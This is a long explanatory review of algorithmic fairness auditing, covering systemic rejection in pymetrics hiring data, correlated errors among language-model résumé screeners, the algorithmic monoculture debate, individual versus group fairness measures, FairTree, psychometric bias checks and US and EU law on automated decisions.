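The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data on race, not of all 1,746. It is corrected for the number of tests, because some positions will cross the threshold by chance when researchers check hundreds of them. Without the correction, the figure is 17.6%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a regulator might reasonably look at the uncorrected figure, because the EEOC can investigate selected employers.

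About 60% of applicants gave no race, so the researchers infer that they have underestimated the total adverse impact. They probably did undercount the people and positions affected, but the share of positions affected could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because positions with missing data may differ from the rest.

These disparities arose even though the games contain no explicit demographic information and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues found them with an ordinary group metric rather than per-person scores. They applied it at the level where employers make decisions, which is also where US guidelines define adverse impact. By contrast, New York City's example calculation for audits of hiring algorithms appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

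### Rejected from all ten

Most applicants in the data applied only once, but about 534,000 applied to several positions. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

The ten-application figure covers only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected from all ten positions. The four-application figure is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. As a rough comparison, if every application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection (the average), about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated their own baseline from each position's rejection rate, and found that the observed rate of rejection from every position was significantly higher for every number of applications.

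This is partly because pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad performance affects every application the person makes to a pymetrics client in that time. In 42 cases, two employers used the same model, so anyone rejected by one would also be rejected by the other, although very few people applied to both.

Excess rejections don't show that the models made mistakes, because any competent screening would reject the applicants least suited to these jobs more often than chance. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell how many of the 21 people would have done the job well.

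### What if everyone applied everywhere?

People may fail repeatedly because they choose unsuitable positions. To investigate this, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through every applicable model. This produced results for 939 people under 495 models. The resulting table is close to the one Xu and colleagues imagine a public agency assembling for Fair-IRT, except that its cells hold recommendations instead of fairness scores.

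Nobody in the sample was rejected by all 495 models. The least successful person was recommended by 52 of them, or 11%. Everybody therefore had some alternative within pymetrics, but they would have needed to know where to apply.

Applying to hundreds of positions is unrealistic, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models the person had actually faced, which left an average of 145 models per person. When they drew applications at random from these models, the share of people rejected every time fell below 0.1% after 25 applications. It would have taken 10 applications if the models had been independent.

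The researchers describe 25 applications as enough to ensure at least one recommendation with high probability, which is true of applicants on average but not of those most at risk. If the least successful person applied to 25 of the 495 models, chosen at random, they would still have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendation. Reducing that chance to below 0.1% would take around 60 applications. A recommendation only gets the application in front of a recruiter.

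### Is this worse than hiring by people?

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The share of applicants who heard from no firm was close to what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. For example, 58.2% of those with two applications got no reply, against an expected 57.7%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that excess systemic rejection may be distinctive to settings where one company assesses everybody.

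The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. As Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, the 108 firms used a mixture of human and algorithmic screening, so it isn't a test of human hiring. A bigger problem is that Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be equally appealing. The reanalysis counted two applications as the same person if they shared characteristics such as name, race, sex and club memberships. The applications differed so little in quality that employers' decisions would have looked nearly independent even if they had all used the same sensible criteria. Real applicants bring the same strengths and weaknesses to every firm. A fair comparison would need real people who applied to several firms that don't share a vendor. The dermatologists' results are a reason not to assume that human decisions would be independent.

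### Language models that agree about applicants

Employers may not avoid the problem by buying from different vendors, because their models can still be alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated markets in which each firm uses a randomly chosen model to rank all the applicants for the same kind of job and interviews the top quarter.

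If 20 firms each rejected 75% of applicants independently, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. In the simulation, the share stayed at around 20%. Limiting the firms to models from one company, or to each company's latest model, raised it only slightly.

Kim and colleagues also analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even if they came from different companies. The résumé experiment used models from 2024, so if this pattern has continued, today's much stronger models may agree even more.

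*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines when in a language model's development this agreement appears. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then post-train it to follow instructions and give useful answers. The researchers tested the base and post-trained versions of ten openly available models. In each of 760 contests, a model chose which of two applicants to call back. The researchers varied one applicant's apparent race, sex and age while keeping the qualifications the same. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other applicant in more than half of the trials.

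The table presents both studies in the same terms. The columns for independent and identical models follow from how each study defines exclusion, assuming that Bone and colleagues' two applicants are evenly matched on average.

| Share of applicants excluded | Independent models | Observed | Identical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 20 firms | 0.3% | about 20% | 75% |
| Bone and colleagues, base versions | 1% | 5.6% | about 50% |
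| Bone and colleagues, post-trained versions | 1% | 17.3% | about 50% |

Most of the increase after post-training seems to come from agreement about qualifications. Measures of how well an applicant matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in base models' decisions and 16.5% in post-trained models'. Demographic traits explained less than 2% in both.

After post-training, exclusion rates nevertheless ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, and age accounted for most of the difference. The average was 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The models tended to favour black and female applicants slightly, so an audit limited to race and sex would have missed that older applicants were excluded most often.

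Bone and colleagues say that post-training worsens inequality in exclusion, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off combinations did grow from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. But the ratio between their exclusion rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8, because exclusion became more common for everybody.

"Exclusion" is also a strong word for this result. All ten models compared the applicant with the same rival, so an excluded applicant is one for whom nearly every model chose that rival instead. In a real market, each application would face different competitors. Kim and colleagues' résumés did compete against a whole pool, but some of the 60 may have been poor matches for the job.

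### If the number of jobs is fixed

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Critics argue that it locks some people out of work altogether. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that monoculture can't increase the number of people without jobs if the number of jobs stays the same. They credit the point to Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023).

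Suppose three firms have one vacancy each and ten people apply. If the firms share a ranking, they hire the top three candidates in turn, and seven people are left without a job. If the firms use different rankings, they may hire different people, but seven are still left without a job.

The same reasoning shows that the example of the ten great candidates assumes there are enough jobs for everyone. When the firms reject different people, all ten candidates get offers, but they can all start work only if there are ten jobs. When the firms reject the same two people, they can hire at most eight. With only eight jobs, two people would miss out either way. Kim and colleagues' 20% has the same limitation, because their firms interview a fixed share of applicants regardless of how many interviews each person already has.

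Even so, monoculture might concentrate the losses on one social group, because a single algorithm is more likely to rank a group last than 90 separate algorithms are to all rank it last. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out under polyculture without any algorithm ranking them last. If every firm ranks someone second and each firm has a different favourite, that person gets no job. They conclude that either system could carry the greater risk, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm ranks some group last, monoculture is sure to exclude a group, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, only polyculture could exclude a whole group.

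Monoculture also benefits the people who do get hired. A candidate whom the shared algorithm ranks highly receives offers from every firm and can take the best one. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, with 60 applicants and 30 vacancies, successful applicants got jobs they liked more when all the firms used the same model. Sending out many applications also mattered less, which favours people who lack the time or money for a long search. With a shared model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when the firms' rankings were random.

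### Where the reply stops working

The argument depends on a fixed number of places. Diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly, and a speech recognition system can understand every speaker. In these cases, breaking up shared mistakes would reduce the number of people with no alternative, if error rates stayed the same. The reply is therefore a strong answer to the hiring version of the objection, but it doesn't answer the results on commercial systems and skin lesions. Lending falls in between, because a bank can make more loans if it finds more good borrowers.

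The number of jobs also doesn't show how long the same people go without one. Hedden and Raghavan consider the worry that monoculture leaves the same people unemployed year after year. They answer that any decent algorithm would update its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications, and that polyculture can also leave out the same people repeatedly. The pymetrics records cast some doubt on the first part of this answer, because for 330 days nothing that applicants learned or achieved could change the game results the models used to assess them.

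Hedden and Raghavan are more sympathetic to two objections about information. Separate algorithms may make different mistakes, so together they can identify good candidates better than one algorithm. In their simulations of 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate. Firms that shared an average of all the separate estimates did best, but someone would have to collect the estimates, and it may not be in anyone's interest to do so.

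The other objection, which they consider perhaps the most compelling, is that a shared system may never collect the evidence that would reveal its mistakes. If a recruiting platform stops showing a candidate after a few recruiters scroll past, it gathers no further evidence about that candidate. A separate platform might have given the person another chance. In a simple simulation of repeated choices between two options, groups that shared all their information more often failed to identify the better option than groups that learned separately. People who are wrongly excluded therefore have a stronger complaint on this ground than one based on the number of jobs.

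### Are some people just hard to judge?

The independence baseline treats everybody as equally likely to be failed. This is unrealistic, and dropping the assumption can produce a lot of systemic failure without any connection between the models. Suppose that three models each have an error rate of 20%, but a quarter of the cases are hard. The models are wrong on 60% of the hard cases and about 6.7% of the easy ones. Even if their mistakes are independent within each type of case, all three will be wrong on

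$$0.25 \times 0.6^3 + 0.75 \times 0.067^3 \approx 5.4\%$$

of cases, nearly seven times the 0.8% that the simple baseline predicts.

Toups and colleagues tried a model of this kind on the commercial systems. The model fit most of the datasets only if 20% to 30% of cases were hard, with error rates two to five times the average. They consider these values quite extreme. They also prefer the simple baseline for their main results because what counts as hard depends on who is judging.

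IRT goes further by giving every case its own difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, compared the two approaches on language models' answers to thousands of exam questions. They estimated each model's chance of getting each question right, subtracted it from the actual result, and checked whether the remainders were correlated between models. Most pairs of models appeared strongly correlated when the estimates ignored question difficulty. Accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and made some slightly negative.

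This could mean that the models were never a monoculture and the same questions were just hard for all of them. But IRT estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so if similar models share a weakness, it will rate the affected questions as difficult. Jo and colleagues showed this with 57 models that predict incomes from census data. When they analysed only the 40 random forests, IRT detected almost no excess agreement, even though the forests were obviously similar. As they added other kinds of model, the same forests began to look strongly correlated.

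Finally, they added 25 artificial models whose chance of success was the same for every person. These models guarantee some disagreement on every case, which makes the estimated difficulties less extreme and raises the apparent monoculture. The researcher's choice of models can therefore raise or lower the apparent monoculture.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. If every possible outcome profile has its own type of person, then each model is certain to fail someone of the type "failed by all", and the models' agreement needs no further explanation. Ordinary IRT is much less flexible, but it also explains away some of the agreement as difficulty.

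Fair-IRT has the same problem, because a person's high difficulty may only reflect a quirk that similar models share. The difficulty parameter shows that the models fail on the same person, but not why. The independence baseline doesn't explain this either, and it counts all agreement as excess, including agreement that an unqualified applicant is unqualified. The systemic failure rate is enough to count the people who have no alternative. The difficulty parameter and the baseline matter when someone wants to know whether more varied models would help.

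Testing whether difficult cases explain these shared failures requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models. Ten people had labelled each image in one of the face datasets, and Toups and colleagues found more systemic failures on images that the labellers disagreed about. But the three systems also failed together more often than expected on images whose labels were unanimous, so ambiguity can't fully explain the failures. Difficulty explains more for skin lesions. On the 356 images that both dermatologists classified correctly, the two models failed together no more often than independent models would. The excess shared failures were on images that the dermatologists had also found hard.

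Researchers can also change what the models share and check whether systemic failures become more or less common. *Picking on the Same Person* did this with credit and census data by training models for different tasks either on the same people or on separate samples from the same source. Sharing the training data generally produced more systemic failures but hardly changed the error rates. With photographs of celebrities, however, models that started from the same large pretrained model failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch, perhaps because the broader pretraining kept them from picking up the quirks of one small dataset.

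## Should per-person measures replace group measures?

Some researchers regard fairness to individuals as the basic standard and group metrics as a crude substitute. Others argue that comparing groups reveals injustices that no single case can show. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of measure seldom conflict once people say what they think caused the differences between groups.

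### The case for putting individuals first

Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar people should get similar predictions because a model can accept two groups equally often and still be blatantly unfair to someone. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of a college that vets majority applicants carefully but fills a proportionate number of places from a minority at random, so that hard-working minority applicants lose places to weaker ones. (Equal opportunity would usually expose the lottery, so the example counts against demographic parity more than against group metrics in general.)

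A broader argument is that group metrics measure fairness to groups, when fairness to each individual is what matters. For example, a woman who is wrongly rejected gains nothing from learning that the model wrongly rejects just as many men.

Individual unfairness can also be easier to prove than group unfairness. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that finite evidence should be enough to prove any breach of an individual standard. Two near-identical applicants with very different predictions are enough to show that a model breaks the similarity condition, whereas a gap between groups in a sample could be due to chance.

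But the proof works only if people agree that the two applicants are similar. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) says individual definitions can be more meaningful than statistical ones, but doubts whether they can be made practical, because they need strong assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people an essentially contested idea, with different meanings in different contexts.

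### Treating everyone equally badly

Fleisher imagines an admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. The system meets the similarity condition because it treats them all alike, but applicants who would have succeeded at college can still complain of unfairness. In another example, the creators of a risk tool raise every defendant's score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between scores don't change, so the tool still meets the condition. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at most a necessary condition for fairness and can't be its definition.

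A defender could reply that these systems are unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher answers that, on one influential view, justice is fairness, and that fairness usually requires treating people in ways that can be justified to them. Fleisher adds that a standard which permits such systems would do little to make machine learning more ethical. This last answer is the most persuasive, because an auditor needs to catch these systems whether they are called unfair, unjust or harmful.

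Another reply is that Dwork and colleagues choose the most useful model that meets the condition, and rejecting everybody would not be useful to a college that wants students. This reply works less well for the risk tool, because "useful" means useful to the organisation. An agency that gets blamed when a released defendant reoffends, but not when it detains someone needlessly, might find inflated scores useful.

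The examples don't favour group metrics either. A system that rejects everyone has equal acceptance and error rates across groups, and everyone's situation test score is 1. An auditor would catch this system by noticing that it accepts 0% of qualified applicants, and would catch the inflated risk scores by comparing them with how many defendants reoffended. Both kinds of fairness measure therefore need an accuracy check as well.

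Fleisher's stronger objection is that people must make moral judgments before they can measure similarity. For example, one university's model favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another's adds points to black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each model can satisfy individual fairness under a suitable similarity measure, and the idea of similarity alone doesn't show which use of race is fair. Fleisher adds that some tasks involve values that people can't put on a common scale, so no single number could measure how similar two applicants are.

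The situation test score doesn't require choosing a similarity measure because it relies on a different moral judgment, that switching the protected attribute should never change a prediction. It would therefore penalize both universities.

### What shows up only in the aggregate

A group metric can detect a bias that is too small to see in any one case. Suppose an automated marker takes 0.3 marks off every essay by a non-native speaker, and its marks also vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single mark that is 0.3 too low could easily be random error. With 100 essays from each group, the standard error of the difference in average marks is about 0.07, so a gap of 0.3 is easy to detect. The situation test would also miss the bias if native language isn't one of the marker's inputs.

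Group comparisons can reveal prejudices in the similarity measure. When the measure is learned from many people's judgments, averaging those judgments removes random mistakes but not a bias the people share. Fleisher suggests pairing learned similarity measures with group metrics for this reason.

A common objection to group statistics is that everyone deserves to be judged as an individual. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, other obligations can override this principle, for example when predictions based on other people's data prevent greater harm. Those predictions still have to be fair, and statistical criteria can help ensure that they are.

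Binns points out that using a predictive model never means judging people as individuals. A model predicts that an applicant will do well because people with similar inputs did well in the past, and anyone with identical inputs gets the same prediction. On this view, individual fairness is group fairness with very small groups. People who want case-by-case judgment therefore have a reason not to use machine learning for the decision.

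### Two applicants with the same score

Equalising group rates can require a firm to treat two people with the same score differently. Suppose five men and five women apply, and the firm can interview six.

| Group | Model's scores |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Women | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |

A single cut-off of 0.55 selects four men and two women. To interview three of each, the firm could use cut-offs of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women. It would then reject the man who scored 0.6 but interview the women who scored 0.6 and 0.5.

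*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument. Suppose a model's scores are distributed differently in two groups, and someone changes them as little as possible to make the distributions equal. The change has to depend on group membership, so some people who started with the same score end up with different ones. This breaks the similarity condition however loosely it is set, because people with identical inputs are at distance zero and so must get the same score.

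Yes-or-no decisions can sometimes satisfy both standards. If the firm could interview eight people, a single cut-off of 0.35 would select four men and four women. How much the standards conflict can therefore depend on the number of interview places.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed 16 works that explicitly address both kinds of fairness. The most common approach is to penalise both kinds of unfairness while training the model:

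$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_G \times \text{group unfairness} + \lambda_I \times \text{individual unfairness}$$

The weights $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_I$ set how much group and individual fairness count. Adjusting them sometimes improves both, but the review found little guidance on how to choose them. It also found that the evidence is narrow. Nine of the 16 works used the Adult data, only nine had public code, and most of the methods assume that developers know everyone's protected attributes. The review establishes that the standards can conflict, but gives no general estimate of how much closing a typical group gap reduces individual fairness.

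In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) describe the same choice for the COMPAS risk tool. They propose letting groups' rates of missed cases differ by a small amount, such as five percentage points, instead of requiring them to be equal. This tolerance would usually reduce the number of opposite decisions about people with the same score, but might not eliminate them.

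### Does the conflict depend on what caused the gap?

Binns would ask the firm why the women scored lower. The table shows how the answer leads to a matching pair of measures.

| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people's raw scores | Check that a given score means the same in each group |
| Unjust circumstances | Compare scores adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

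Suppose that unjust circumstances have lowered every woman's score by 0.2. Adding this back gives the women 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A single cut-off of 0.65 now selects three men and three women, the same people as the separate cut-offs did. On this assumption, the man and the woman who both scored 0.6 were not equally qualified, so individual fairness allows treating them differently and no longer conflicts with group fairness.

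The problem returns if the firm is unsure of the correction. If the true figure is 0.1, a man and a woman tie for the sixth interview, and whether the firm meets demographic parity depends on how it breaks the tie. An average correction is also wrong for any woman whose circumstances disadvantaged her more or less than the average. Adjusting for the circumstances themselves would be better where records allow it. Binns gives the example of an applicant who took an exam in a second language and may be more able than someone with the same mark who didn't.

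Binns is right that much of the dispute is really about what causes group differences. But a firm that doesn't know the cause still has to choose between two people who each scored 0.6.

### Nobody can observe one person's risk

One way to judge a prediction is to compare it with the person's true chance of success, but each person has only one outcome, which isn't enough to measure that chance. An employer can see whether a recruit does well, but can't hire the same person a hundred times and count the successes.

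Dawid (2014) asks in *On Individual Risk* whether a probability can belong to one person. For example, software might estimate that a named patient has a 26% chance of committing a violent act in the next several months. Such figures usually come from data on other people who are similar in some way, but everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 70% of past recruits with a degree did well, but only 50% of past recruits with a career break did. Ana has both, so either figure could apply to her. Narrowing the group to people who match Ana in every respect would leave only Ana. Philosophers call this difficulty in choosing a group the reference class problem.

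Dawid concludes that there is no entirely satisfactory way to get from group frequencies to one person's risk. The alternative is to start with predictions for individuals and test them against what happens in groups. This leads to essentially unique values, but only relative to a particular body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. Dawid still thinks people can make practical use of individual risk if they are aware of these problems.

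Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, also accept that individual probabilities are unknowable. If 55 of 100 applicants with the same inputs do well, the records would look the same whether each had a 55% chance or 55 were certain to succeed and 45 were certain to fail. But Roth and colleagues prove that two parties who share the same data need not keep disagreeing substantially. The following invented case, in which two models make predictions for 1,000 applicants, shows why.

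| Applicants | Model A | Model B | Share who did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Other 500 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The models are equally accurate overall, but their predictions differ by 0.30 for every applicant. The method of Roth and colleagues picks out a large set of people for whom one model's prediction is much higher than the other's, such as the first 500, and checks their actual outcomes. With a gap of 0.30, at least one prediction must be wrong by 0.15 or more, and here both are. Moving both models to 0.55 for these applicants removes the disagreement and reduces each model's average squared error for them by 0.15² = 0.0225. Repeating the check corrects the predictions for the other 500. Each correction makes a model measurably more accurate, so the process can't go on for long.

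Roth and colleagues explain why this is compatible with the experiments that found many equally good but conflicting models. Those models came from a restricted type, such as neural networks of a particular design, and a corrected model need not belong to that type.

The method guarantees that the models nearly agree for most people, but that isn't always enough. Predictions of 0.495 and 0.505 nearly agree, but a cut-off of 0.5 turns them into opposite decisions. The models will also still differ substantially for a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest passing these cases to experts or using the most favourable prediction, which they argue is practical because such cases are rare. Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk rule uses the most favourable prediction for prisoners.

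These limits matter most for complaints that a prediction was wrong for one person. Someone who did well despite a predicted 0.3 chance of doing well hasn't shown that the prediction was bad, because about 30% of people with well-calibrated predictions of 0.3 do well. The situation test score and self-consistency avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's true risk.

### Auditing many groups at once

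One compromise is to compare many more groups. Suppose a model accepts every man under 40 and every woman over 40, and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of age and sex are equally common, men and women are each accepted 50% of the time, and so are younger and older people. Neither comparison shows a disparity, even though the model rejects every older man and every younger woman. In 2018, Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering and proposed auditing large collections of subgroups.

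The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Wu and colleagues give the example of a survey with six options for religion, seven for race and 20 for country of origin. This makes 840 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 people would have about 12 in each on average. Testing every combination at the usual 5% level would also flag about 42 of them even if the model were perfectly fair.

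Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with the size problem by using a fixed list of large, overlapping groups. Within each group, predictions have to match average outcomes. For example, if many women over 40 have predictions near 0.6, about 60% of those women should do well. The requirement doesn't equalise selection rates, and Roth and colleagues note that two multicalibrated models can still disagree about many individuals. If the list included every person as a group of one, only the true individual probabilities would meet the requirement, and nobody can observe those.

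An auditor may not know which groups to list. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, presents a method that searches for them. It sorts people by a characteristic such as age and adds up the model's errors in that order:

$$W_k = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar{R})$$

Here $R_i$ is the prediction for person $i$ minus the true value, $\bar{R}$ is the average error, $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $n$ is the number of people. If errors are unrelated to age, they roughly cancel out and the running total stays near zero. A total above 1.358 or below −1.358 is statistically significant if the auditor tests only one characteristic.

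Suppose a model marks 400 essays with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. If it marks each of the 200 youngest writers 0.15 lower than its average error would suggest, the scaled total after those 200 essays is −30/(0.5 × 20) = −3, which is clearly significant. FairTree would split the sample at that age and search each part again. It runs a similar test on the squared errors to find groups for whom the model is merely less reliable. Debelak suggests that a consistent bias may require changes to training, while unreliability often calls for more data about the group.

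In simulations with 500 people and a fairly small bias against a minority, the recommended version of FairTree detected the bias 91% of the time when the minority had 100 members but only 32% of the time when it had 50. With a bias twice as large, it correctly identified a minority of 50 in 93% of runs. It also sometimes failed to separate related causes. When boys and girls tended to choose different essay topics and the bias concerned only the topic, it reached the right answer in 66% of runs.

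Debelak also planted errors in predictions for the Adult census data, including a constant error for everyone under 25. FairTree detected the errors, but it put the age boundary at 35 instead of 25 when Debelak grouped ages by decade, so using exact ages matters. The characteristics tested did not include race or sex.

FairTree could miss a perfect case of gerrymandering. If a model overrates younger men and older women and underrates everyone else by the same amount, the errors cancel out within each age group and each sex. FairTree then finds no first split and stops. In Debelak's simulations, it always found a bias against boys who wrote on one topic, but that bias also shows up when boys are compared with girls, so the result doesn't show whether FairTree can detect errors that cancel out.

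### The testing field's check on single questions

FairTree adapts a technique from educational testing. As well as estimating a curve for every question, test designers compare groups, because the same curve may not fit everyone. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly because they belong to different groups. A question is free of DIF if

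$$P(X=1 \mid \theta) = P(X=1 \mid \theta, G)$$

where $X=1$ is a correct answer, $\theta$ is ability and $G$ is the group. Suppose that 70% of boys and 50% of girls answer a question correctly. If the figures are the same among boys and girls of equal ability, the question probably favours boys. If the gap disappears among pupils of equal ability, the question is not the cause.

Testers can't observe ability directly, so they often match people by their total marks. This works poorly if many questions share the same bias, because the total is then biased too.

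Fair-IRT uses the curves from testing but not this check. People take the place of test questions in Fair-IRT, so the closest equivalent would be to check whether a person's curve differs between kinds of model of equal ability, such as linear models and random forests. This might reveal people whom one kind treats well and another treats badly, although 24 models would leave few of each kind to compare.

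The check also applies to a single predictive model. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* describes measurement bias in psychological assessment as a trained model working differently for different subgroups. For example, a model might give men and women different scores on a personality trait when their true levels of the trait are the same.

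*Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (*Psychometrika*, 2026) argues that machine learning should adopt more than this one test. Its main lesson is to check what the data measure before checking whether the decisions are fair. The SAT, a US college admissions test, used to deduct a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. Cautious students could lose out by leaving questions blank. According to the article, this is unfair if the test isn't meant to measure willingness to take risks, even if all groups are equally cautious and even if caution predicts college grades. In that case, neither comparing groups nor switching a protected attribute would detect the problem.

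The same concern applies to the outcome a model predicts. If "did well" means a good rating from a manager, and managers underrate women, a model can match the ratings perfectly and still be unfair. Metrics that treat the ratings as the truth, including equal opportunity, will not detect this. *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* recommends first using psychometric methods to establish that the measurements mean the same thing for everyone, then using machine-learning metrics to examine the decisions.

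### What does the law require?

US hiring rules rely mainly on group comparisons. The four-fifths rule is one, although the EEOC has moved to withdraw the guidelines that contain it. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers that use these tools must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The audit must include impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that produce scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a passing ratio or require any per-person measure.

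US law also restricts how employers can close a gap. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits them from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. The firm with six interviews could calculate the gap between men and women, but if its model counts as an employment test, it could not use cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.45 to close that gap. It would have to look for a different model or different inputs.

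Wu and colleagues match group fairness to disparate impact, the legal term for neutral practices that harm one group more than others, and individual unfairness to disparate treatment. The second match is loose because disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, while the similarity condition also forbids unequal treatment for any other irrelevant reason.

EU law gives individuals more ways to challenge a decision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can generally refuse fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception for contracts or consent applies, they can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and complain to a data protection authority.

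In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. One way to do this may be to say how much different data would have changed the result. This resembles a situation test, but it can cover any input, such as income, and doesn't by itself show discrimination.

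The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, and lets people complain to a regulator. The EU has been revising the timetable for its high-risk rules, so the right to an explanation may not apply yet.

Group evidence still matters in Europe. A complainant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer, and national rules may allow statistics for this purpose. An explanation of one decision would rarely reveal that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages women as a group.

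### Matching the measure to the question

The measures answer different questions and need different data.

| Audit question | Measure | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model select one group more often? | Demographic parity, impact ratio | Decisions and protected attributes |
| Does it make more mistakes about one group? | Equal opportunity, equalised odds | The same, plus true outcomes |
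| Are its probabilities accurate across many known groups? | Multicalibration | Predictions, true outcomes and enough people in each group |
| Which groups does it predict badly? | FairTree | Predictions, true outcomes and people's characteristics |
| Does a test question work differently for equally able people? | DIF analysis | Answers, group membership and a sound measure of ability |
| Do similar people get similar predictions? | Similarity condition | Predictions and an agreed measure of similarity |
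| Does this person's prediction depend directly on sex? | Situation test score | Access to a model that uses sex as an input |
| Would this person have fared better with a different sex and its consequences? | Counterfactual fairness | Access to the model and a defensible causal model |
| Did the outcome depend on chance in training? | Self-consistency | Many retrained versions of the model |
| Which models treat this person fairly? | Response matrix, with or without Fair-IRT | Per-person scores from several models, which must vary in fairness for Fair-IRT |
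| Does every available model fail this person? | Systemic failure | Results for the same person from every model, plus the true outcome if failure means error |

Access to data and models often limits the choice. A regulator with only an employer's records can compare selection rates but can't retrain the model or rerun it with an applicant's recorded sex changed. A vendor can retrain and rerun the model but may never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. The applicant usually has neither the model nor anyone else's results, so depends on the regulator or the vendor to make the comparison.
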